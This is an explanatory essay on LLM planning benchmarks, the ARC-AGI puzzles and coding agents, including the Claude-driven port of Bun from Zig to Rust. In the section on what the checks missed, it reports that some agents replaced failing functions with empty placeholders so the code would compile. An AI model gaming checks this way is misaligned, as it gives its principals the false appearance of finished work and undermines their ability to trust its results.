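Planning is difficult because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of objects. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, but ten can be arranged in about 59 million. Planners therefore compute better heuristics from the problem description, for instance by solving an easier version in which actions never make a fact false. Many also accept any valid plan, because finding the shortest can take much longer. The planner contains nothing specific to blocks, so the same program can schedule lifts or deliveries.

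### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced the best-known planning test for LLMs in *PlanBench* (2022). Its Blocksworld problems describe the rules and the starting position in English, and the model writes a plan. Each move takes two steps, one to pick up the block and one to put it down.

A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but renames the actions and conditions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a wording in which picking up a block is called "attack" and the state of holding it is called "pain". The new names make the problem harder for a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks, but they make no difference to a planner.

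GPT-4 did badly on most of the original Blocksworld tests. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), models before OpenAI's o1 solved at most a few percent of the Mystery problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. The preview version of o1, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of 600 ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of the Mystery problems and 37.3 percent of those with random names. These problems had only three to five blocks, and o1's accuracy fell quickly on longer problems.

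Newer scores vary widely. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent of Mystery problems without a planner, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 33 percent. But the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent across the paper's four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore reflect its settings, such as how long it could reason, more than its ability. An LLM graded the answers, which is less reliable than checking each step against the rules.

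### LLMs against the best planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, and they added newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including problems with up to 477 blocks. Each LLM had one attempt, without tools, and a validation program checked the plan. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

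| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLM | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LLM | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | LLM | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | LLM | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's overall lead over the best planner is small, but the results vary widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while the best planner solved 34. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 problems, and including Gemini as an option would raise this to 282. A company with many different planning problems might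 therefore want both Gemini and the planners.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with the random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so similar problems in its training data may have helped it. However, it solved only seven fewer problems in the four domains that it never recognised.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a system needs an explicit planner to solve long planning problems, although Gemini may have learned partly from planners or checkers during training. Planners still have practical advantages. They run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. They are also far better at finding shortest plans. Corrêa and colleagues gave the LLMs each problem in PDDL, so the LLMs did not have to turn it into a precise description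 themselves.

LLMs also have trouble recognising that a problem has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 50 problems written in English, ten of them impossible. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 percent of the solvable problems, but the models recognised impossible ones in fewer than 10 percent of attempts. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as much text as a direct request but brought no clear gain.

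The models did worse when they had to act in a simulator, where a single illegal action ended the attempt. The best success rate there was 40 percent. A model could have avoided this drop by writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. Instead, the models mostly acted without checking the current state.

### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that LLMs should suggest plans and other programs should check them, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. In the three-block problem, an LLM might propose putting A on B straight away. The checker rejects this because C is still on A and sends the reason back to the LLM. The LLM revises its plan, and the loop continues until the checker accepts one or the attempts run out.

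Every plan that passes is valid, provided the checker has the right rules. But the loop may never find a valid plan, and it cannot prove that none exists. More attempts help only if the LLM can propose a correct plan. If each attempt has an independent 40 percent chance of being right, five attempts give a 92 percent chance of finding one.

Whether the checker is independent of the LLM seems to matter. In earlier experiments that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues review, reliable external checkers improved LLMs' plans, while having an LLM criticise its own plans made them worse.

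### Apple's puzzle study

Researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models have a more basic weakness. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

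To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need seven moves, and ten need 1,023.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on medium-sized puzzles, but both types failed almost completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to reason for less time, although most had plenty of their allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

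As in long proofs, small errors add up. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right has about a 36 percent chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves. To succeed 95 percent of the time, it would have to get 99.995 percent of moves right. Claude's error rate per move must also have been higher on larger puzzles. With eight disks, its first mistake typically came around move 40. If it made one mistake every 40 moves on average, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46 percent of the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time.

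Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models were hitting limits on answer length. A move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that an LLM writes), so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 disks. Some models also stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. But Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models made illegal moves early in their answers. The length limit therefore cannot explain most of the failures at eight disks.

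Lawsen correctly objected that the study had counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the unsolvable cases and noted that models were already failing at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

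Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the method is well known and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. That is a reasonable aim for a study of reasoning, but the program would be enough for a user who needs 32,767 correct moves. Whether AI is transformative depends on what the whole system can do, including any code it writes and runs.

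In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke written by AI. Lawsen says that Claude Opus did most of the writing, but the reply's point about unsolvable puzzles was right. Newer models are a bigger problem for Apple's conclusion, because they have done much better on long plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that LLMs could write valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a lift. The collapse at around 100 moves was therefore a weakness of early-2025 models, at least on those puzzles, rather than a general limit on LLMs.

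### A robot plays the Tower of Hanoi

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University compared a hybrid system with a neural network on a robotic version of the puzzle in *The Price Is Not Right*. A simulated robot arm moves blocks between marked areas instead of disks between pegs. The neural network, π0, takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces the arm's movements. In the hybrid, a classical planner chooses the moves and small neural networks carry them out.

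| | π0 alone | π0 with optimal plans supplied | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training, in megajoules | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt, in kilojoules | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid learned from only 50 demonstrations of stacking, and nobody wrote the rules of the puzzle for it. But people labelled the steps in those demonstrations, and the hybrid also received a list of feasible transitions between them. A symbolic solver worked out the PDDL rules from these. The designers also built a separate object detector and divided the arm's behaviour into individual skills, and the user specified the start and the goal. π0 learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games, but its only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi". It had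 to infer the rules from images and movements.

The comparison is therefore uneven, and the headline result is weaker evidence about planning than it seems. Duggan and colleagues report that π0 failed mainly because it could not place blocks accurately. If it succeeds at a single move 87 percent of the time, its chance of completing seven in a row is 0.87⁷, or about 38 percent. For the hybrid, at 99 percent per move, the chance is 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent. These figures are close to the observed 34 and 95 percent, so more reliable movement could explain nearly all of the difference on three blocks. Giving π0 optimal plans did not help, because the version that received them was even worse at single moves.

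A better test of the planner would replace it with GPT-5 and keep the hybrid's controllers, but Duggan and colleagues did not run one. In a separate test, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan from pictures in 84 percent of 50 attempts. If the hybrid's controllers carried out such plans as well as they carried out the planner's, the combined system would succeed about 80 percent of the time.

The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the planner. Neither system had trained on it, and the hybrid computed a new plan. π0 tended to repeat its movements from the three-block puzzle, where the first move puts the top block in a different place than the four-block puzzle requires. But π0 also failed when it had the right instructions, so planning was not its only problem.

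The hybrid used about an eightieth as much energy as π0 in training and a tenth as much in each three-block attempt. The training figure leaves out π0's original training, which would widen the gap. But that training also prepared π0 for many other tasks, whereas Marcus, who welcomes the study as support for hybrids, concedes that this hybrid is "purpose-built". The figures also leave out the time people spent designing the hybrid and labelling its data.

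### Who writes the problem description

A planner needs a formal description of the problem. Specialists have usually written these descriptions, and still do for many industrial solvers, but LLMs can now do much of this work. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an LLM agent that writes a PDDL description, tests it with planning tools and corrects it. A planner using these descriptions produced applicable plans for 89.6 percent of the test problems, compared with up to 74.5 percent for LLMs that planned directly and up to 45.3 percent for earlier methods of writing descriptions.

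La Malfa and colleagues found a larger gain for GPT-5.4. When it described the problem for a planner instead of writing the plan itself, its score on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33 to 100 percent. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing, because it already solved 97 percent by itself. Neither model improved much on everyday problems such as arranging meetings and trips. The planner was therefore most useful where the LLM planned badly but could still describe the problem correctly.

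For a robot, the description also has to match what its cameras show. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), an image-processing model explores a scene and writes down its initial state. A tree search then plans using explicit rules. Fairly small open models did much better with this arrangement than larger models that chose actions directly from images.

As with other solvers, a planner's guarantee covers only the description it receives. Suppose an LLM describes the three-block problem but omits the rule that a block can move only if nothing is on it. The planner will then return a two-move plan that puts B on C and then A on B. Since C is still on A, this would place A on a tower that stands on A. The mistake is easy to see with three blocks, but in a warehouse with thousands of items, a missing condition could go unnoticed until a robot tries to carry out the plan.

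## The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019 to expose what he saw as a basic weakness of deep learning. He expected networks to fail on puzzles unlike their training data, and he thought program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces the examples, was a more promising route. The scores since then are therefore evidence about both his prediction and the methods.

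### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone does not count for much, because a developer can buy it with built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaGo Zero plays Go superbly, but only after millions of games. A simplified version of Chollet's 2019 formula is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

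Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the data it learns from. Nobody can calculate this value for a real system, because the exact definitions depend on the length of the shortest program for each task, and no general procedure can find that length.

The test approximates the formula by giving every solver the same small amount of experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically have before age four.

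A small puzzle in the style of the test might look like this, with each digit standing for a colour, 0 for the background and a slash for the start of a new row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 110 / 100 / 002 | 011 / 001 / 000 |
| Second example | 003 / 403 / 003 | 300 / 300 / 300 |
| Test | 500 / 550 / 006 | ? |

The rule "keep colour 1" fits the first example but not the second, which has no colour 1. "Keep the largest shape and mirror it from left to right" fits both and gives 005 / 055 / 000. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and usually about three examples. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

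The puzzles come in public and hidden sets. Anyone can study the public puzzles and add whatever their program lacks to solve them. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the test, uses a semi-private set to test commercial models. These puzzles pass through the servers of the models' owners, who could in principle see them. ARC Prize keeps a fully private set for its contests.

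### From hand-written operations to LLM-written programs

The winner of the first contest in 2020, a programmer known as icecuber, used no neural network. He wrote 142 operations on grids, such as cropping, mirroring and picking out the largest shape. His program tried chains of these operations and kept the chains that reproduced the examples. The puzzle above would need a chain of only two operations, and there are 20,164 such chains. There are about 407 million chains of four, so the program saved time by treating chains that produced the same grid as a single chain.

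A brute-force search program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles. Chollet could fairly take this as support for his view, since deep learning entries did far worse. But he didn't consider brute-force search to be intelligence either, and he later left puzzles it could solve out of the second version of the test.

Language models at first did little better than the early networks. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the puzzles when it wrote down the answer directly. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead had it write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. Ordinary software ran them on the examples, discarded most of the failures and used the best programs on the test grid. This method scored 50 percent on public puzzles and a little over 40 percent on the semi-private set. GPT-4o could replace icecuber's list of operations because Python can express almost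 any rule and the model was good at producing programs worth trying. The symbolic check against the examples was still essential, because it picked out the few good programs among thousands of bad ones.

### Retraining on each puzzle

The leading teams in the 2024 contest used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights separately for every puzzle. It works roughly like this:

1. The program hides the output of one example and trains the network to predict it from the others.
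2. It creates more practice puzzles by turning or reflecting all the grids together and swapping colours. If the grids above turn by 90 degrees, the rule becomes "mirror from top to bottom", but the puzzle still makes sense.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network on these versions.
4. The network answers several versions of the test puzzle. The program turns each answer back and chooses the most consistent one.

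Combining eight orientations with every possible swap of nine colours produces up to 2.9 million versions of one puzzle, so a handful of examples is enough for gradient descent. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test's second version, the team MindsAI scored 55.5 percent on the private set. The ARChitects scored 53.5 percent but won the prize because they published their code. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT found that the retraining raised accuracy up to sixfold compared with the same network without it.

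People supplied the knowledge that a rule should still hold when the grid is rotated or recoloured, much as Polis and Ilin did with rotated letters. But the method needs no list of operations and never produces an explicit rule. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) also combines the grid's symmetries with adaptation to each task, using a transformer that encodes a puzzle in only 125 tokens.

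### The o3 result

On 28 October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) that deep learning was not enough to win the prize. Less than two months later, OpenAI's unreleased o3 scored above 75 percent on the semi-private set when sampling 6 answers per puzzle, and 88 percent when sampling 1,024. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, puts the cost per puzzle at about $200 for the first setting and more than $1,000 for the second. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public training puzzles.

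Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching for programs written in ordinary language. On this reading, a line of reasoning such as "find the largest shape, then flip it" is a program, and o3 tries many of them. OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply, as an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. Both descriptions can be accurate, but nobody had built a separate program synthesiser into o3, and the network had learned whatever search it did. This counts against the prediction as Knoop and Chollet worded it in October.

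By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75 percent, at $0.49 per puzzle, about one four-hundredth of o3's cost.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the refinement loop

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. In May 2025 the best models solved about 3 percent of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

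The main idea behind the progress that followed is what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. A program proposes an answer, gets feedback on it and tries to improve it. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes one that writes its rules in English:

1. The LLM Grok 4 writes 30 sets of instructions for solving the puzzle.
2. The system tests each set on the examples. If one reproduces them all, the loop can stop.
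3. Otherwise, Grok revises each of the five best sets separately.
4. If none of those is perfect, Grok sees the five best sets together and writes five new ones that combine their ideas.

The loop makes at most 40 attempts, compared with Greenblatt's 8,000. Its check is weaker than Lean's, because a rule can fit every example and still be wrong for the test grid. In the small puzzle above, the rule "keep the shape that reaches the top row" would also pass the check.

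Chollet and colleagues compare the same model with and without a refinement loop. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31 percent of the puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle. In a loop built by the company Poetiq, it solved 54 percent at $31 per puzzle, about 38 times the cost. Chollet and colleagues also class test-time training as a refinement loop, because it repeatedly improves a network's weights based on its errors. The term is useful for describing what the systems have in common, but it covers so many methods that their success is little evidence about whether symbolic programs are needed.

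| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, May 2025 | about 3% | varied | semi-private |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | private |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | semi-private |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | semi-private |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 | semi-private |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with code, February 2026 | 85.3% | not given | public |

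ARC Prize listed Opus 4.5 as the top verified commercial model in December 2025. The last row comes from *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), in which the company Symbolica reports on its own system, an LLM that writes and runs code as it works.

Some of this rise may reflect familiarity with the test. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours the test assigns to those numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the test. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. The hidden puzzles are new but similar to the public ones, so a model can prepare for them by training on the public ones. Chollet and colleagues could not say how many points this added. Familiarity probably cannot explain the whole rise, since models also had access to the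 public puzzles in early 2025, when they scored about 3 percent.

### Cheap specialists

Several much smaller systems look for the shortest description of a puzzle, measured as the length of a rule plus the length of any corrections it needs. This principle, called minimum description length, is a way to choose between rules that fit equally well or nearly so.

Suppose the rules for the small puzzle are written in a language with 64 operations, so naming one takes 6 bits. Listing the 18 output cells of the two examples without any rule takes about 60 bits, because each cell has ten possible colours. The rule "mirror" takes 6 bits but leaves one wrong cell in each grid. Correcting a cell means giving its position and colour, which takes about 7.5 bits, so the total is 21 bits. "Keep the largest shape, then mirror" takes 12 bits and needs no corrections, so it is the shortest of the three descriptions.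 In Bayesian terms, a description of L bits has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so the 12-bit description is about 500 times as probable as the 21-bit one.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, applies this principle with a neural network. It starts each puzzle with random weights and no other training data, then uses gradient descent to shorten its description of that puzzle. The network has only 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

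Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and was also not pretrained on text. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working values. It updates the working values several times, then the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It reached 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that the puzzles do not require a huge network full of general knowledge. However, both systems scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, where a puzzle often combines several rules.

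AlexNot searches for programs that compress the examples, using an evolutionary algorithm and no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Hand-written pattern-matchers detect features such as a repeated shape and suggest which changes to try. Case and Danger report a score of 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time, or $0.000035, per puzzle. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle.

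The low cost is impressive, but the score needs more caution because it comes from public puzzles, which anyone writing pattern-matchers can look at first. Case and Danger compare it with the leading scores in the 2025 contest, which came from private puzzles. Their combination of AlexNot and NVARC is better evidence, because it scored 31.53 percent on the hidden puzzles behind the contest's leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's published 24.03 percent. The two scores may come from different hidden sets, though, since NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, calls 24.03 percent a public leaderboard score while Chollet and colleagues list it as private. If most of the gain is real, AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, at almost no extra cost.

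Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They also used the method to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, a task closer to scientific work than coloured-grid puzzles. However, large models solve several times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the 2026 contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 percent on private puzzles within strict computing limits. Meeting it would combine the accuracy of the large models with computing use closer to that of the small ones.

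### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a program that wins by trying everything gets little credit. At launch the best model scored 0.5 percent, although people can solve every game.

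GPT-6 Astra's results in September depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each full run to the nearest $100:

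| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

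The same model gained more than 35 points at every setting when it could keep its reasoning, and the runs cost less. Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

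Much of what looked like an inability to learn the games was therefore a memory problem, which is a reason to distrust low scores as well as high ones. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent is also unfair, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

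Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize says the adapter manages memory and gives no hints about particular games. The adapter also contains no planner or other symbolic reasoner, so the difference in scores between the harnesses does not show that a model needs one.

Astra did produce its own symbols. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" in its notes, a private shorthand for moving coloured mechanisms by set amounts. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver, a model of moving patrols and a check that compared its predictions with what happened. Those programs serve the same purpose as icecuber's operations, except that no person wrote them in advance.

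Results on the public games are much less informative. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and that a weaker model then scored 96 percent by reading the manuals the agent had written. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a 95.3 percent entry by ARC Prize itself, which built as much human intelligence as possible into the harness. People had already solved the games, so that score is almost no evidence of the model's ability. The same leaderboard lists a score of 38.1 percent, at a cost of $18,000, for DreamTeam, in which six agents build and revise an executable model of each game.

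Adding components to a system does not always help. ARC Prize describes a June 2026 entry whose developer had added a generator of alternative moves and an arbiter to choose between them, but its best run had both turned off.

### What remains of Chollet's argument

Chollet was right that larger networks trained as they were in 2019 would not be enough alone. The big gains on ARC-AGI-1 came from systems that did substantial work on each new puzzle, by writing programs, retraining or reasoning at length. If he meant that deep learning would need a hand-built program search, he was wrong. His prediction could still be defended by calling a model's reasoning a search for programs, but then almost any success deep learning could have had would fit it.

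His view has since changed. In 2024 he said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet reprints the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and credits him with a "steadfast belief" that LLMs will not bring general intelligence any closer. In a January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues are much more favourable to LLMs. They compare the importance of inventing reasoning models to that of inventing transformers, and say no new science is needed to automate tasks where the training data cover the subject and a verifier can supply feedback. They still say that machines that adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovations are science fiction, and they call for ways to separate reasoning from knowledge.

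Astra's results also weaken part of that argument. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems to learn a game, but Astra used fewer than the median person on 96 percent of levels. However, this comparison counts only Astra's moves in the game, while experience in Chollet's formula includes everything a system has learned from. A model trained on a large part of the internet may need few moves because so much is already familiar to it. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not consider it general intelligence, partly because the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals.

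Chollet is now working on an alternative at Ndea, the company he and Knoop started in 2025. Ndea aims to replace the network's millions of weights with the shortest program that explains the data, and to find that program by search instead of gradient descent. If this worked, a system could learn from very little data, and the rule it learned would apply unchanged to a grid of any size.

Programs are hard to search for because they have no gradient to follow. A small change to a neural network's weight usually changes the loss only a little, so gradient descent can find a direction that reduces it. Changing "largest" to "smallest" in a program can change every cell of the output, so a program one step from the right answer may look no better than a random one. Ndea hopes to use deep learning to guide the search, as AlphaZero's network guides its choice of moves. Ndea does not appear to have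 published benchmark results. CompressARC and AlexNot make the idea plausible for rules a few steps long, but there are more than 10²¹ ten-step chains of icecuber's 142 operations, and useful programs are often thousands of lines long.

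## Coding agents

A coding agent is an LLM connected to the tools programmers use, so it can read files, change them and run the code. Some agents now work on programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, and companies pay billions of dollars for coding agents. They alternate between using a neural network and running explicitly programmed software, so advocates of deep learning and of symbolic AI both claim credit for the agents' success.

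### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose the program that produces an online shop's daily report crashes on days without orders because it divides by the number of orders to calculate the average delivery time. An employee asks a coding agent to fix it.

| Step | Neural or explicit |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the LLM the request and a list of tools | explicit |
| The LLM asks to search the files for "delivery time" | neural |
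| The harness runs the search and returns the code | explicit |
| The LLM adds a line that returns the word "none" if there are no orders | neural |
| The compiler rejects the change, because this function has to return a number | explicit |
| The LLM reads the error message and returns 0 instead | neural |
| The compiler accepts this, but a test fails because it expects a blank | explicit |
| The LLM lets the function return either a number or nothing, and prints a blank for nothing | neural |
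| All the tests pass | explicit |
| The LLM decides that the work is finished | neural |

The compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, applies fixed logical rules to the whole program. A test runs the program on only one case and compares the result with the expected one. This test caught the misleading zero because somebody had thought about days without orders. Developers also use tests to train networks, rewarding them for changes that pass, much as AlphaProof learned from Lean.

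### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a language called Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May.

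In Zig, programmers must write code to release memory the program no longer needs. If they release the same memory twice, or use it after releasing it, the program may crash. Rust's compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects most code that contains these mistakes. Sumner wanted a symbolic checker to catch mistakes that programmers had previously had to avoid by paying attention.

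He ran the port through about 50 workflows. A workflow is a loop in ordinary code that hands out tasks to copies of Claude, collects reviews of their work and has the corrections applied. The main stages were:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
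2. The agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust and two others looked for mistakes. At the peak, 64 copies produced 1,300 lines a minute.
3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. The workflow sorted them by component and file, and the agents used the list as a queue of tasks.
4. The agents got simple commands running and then worked on the tests. Within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
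5. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours, although it gives the number of errors as 1,600.

The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. But he says he would never have spent a year on it, and would realistically have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The agents therefore made it worthwhile to do a project that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and the value of that is harder to estimate than a saving in wages.

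The Rust port of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the port used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. Anthropic has used the port in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the Claude Code program on his computer.

### What the checks missed

When Sumner asked the agents to get all the components to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The compiler accepts placeholders because it checks whether code follows the rules of Rust, not whether it does anything useful. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

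The reviewers were also neural networks. Each saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. If two reviewers each missed 30 percent of such bugs independently, together they would miss only 9 percent. Copies of the same model probably share some blind spots, though, so the real benefit is likely smaller.

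Instructions to a network are not always enough. The tests could use up a machine's memory or start thousands of processes, so Sumner used the operating system to limit what each one could do, because he needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide. Marra and colleagues make the same distinction between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing it. An explicit layer that blocks forbidden actions, which they call a shield, works even when the network does not follow its instructions, provided the designers anticipated the problem.

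The port also introduced 19 known regressions (bugs in things that used to work), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code put a necessary action inside an `assert`, a check that a condition holds, and the action ran in every build. The Rust version put it inside `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users receive. The feature therefore worked during development but broke after release, and more than a million individual checks had not caught the bug.

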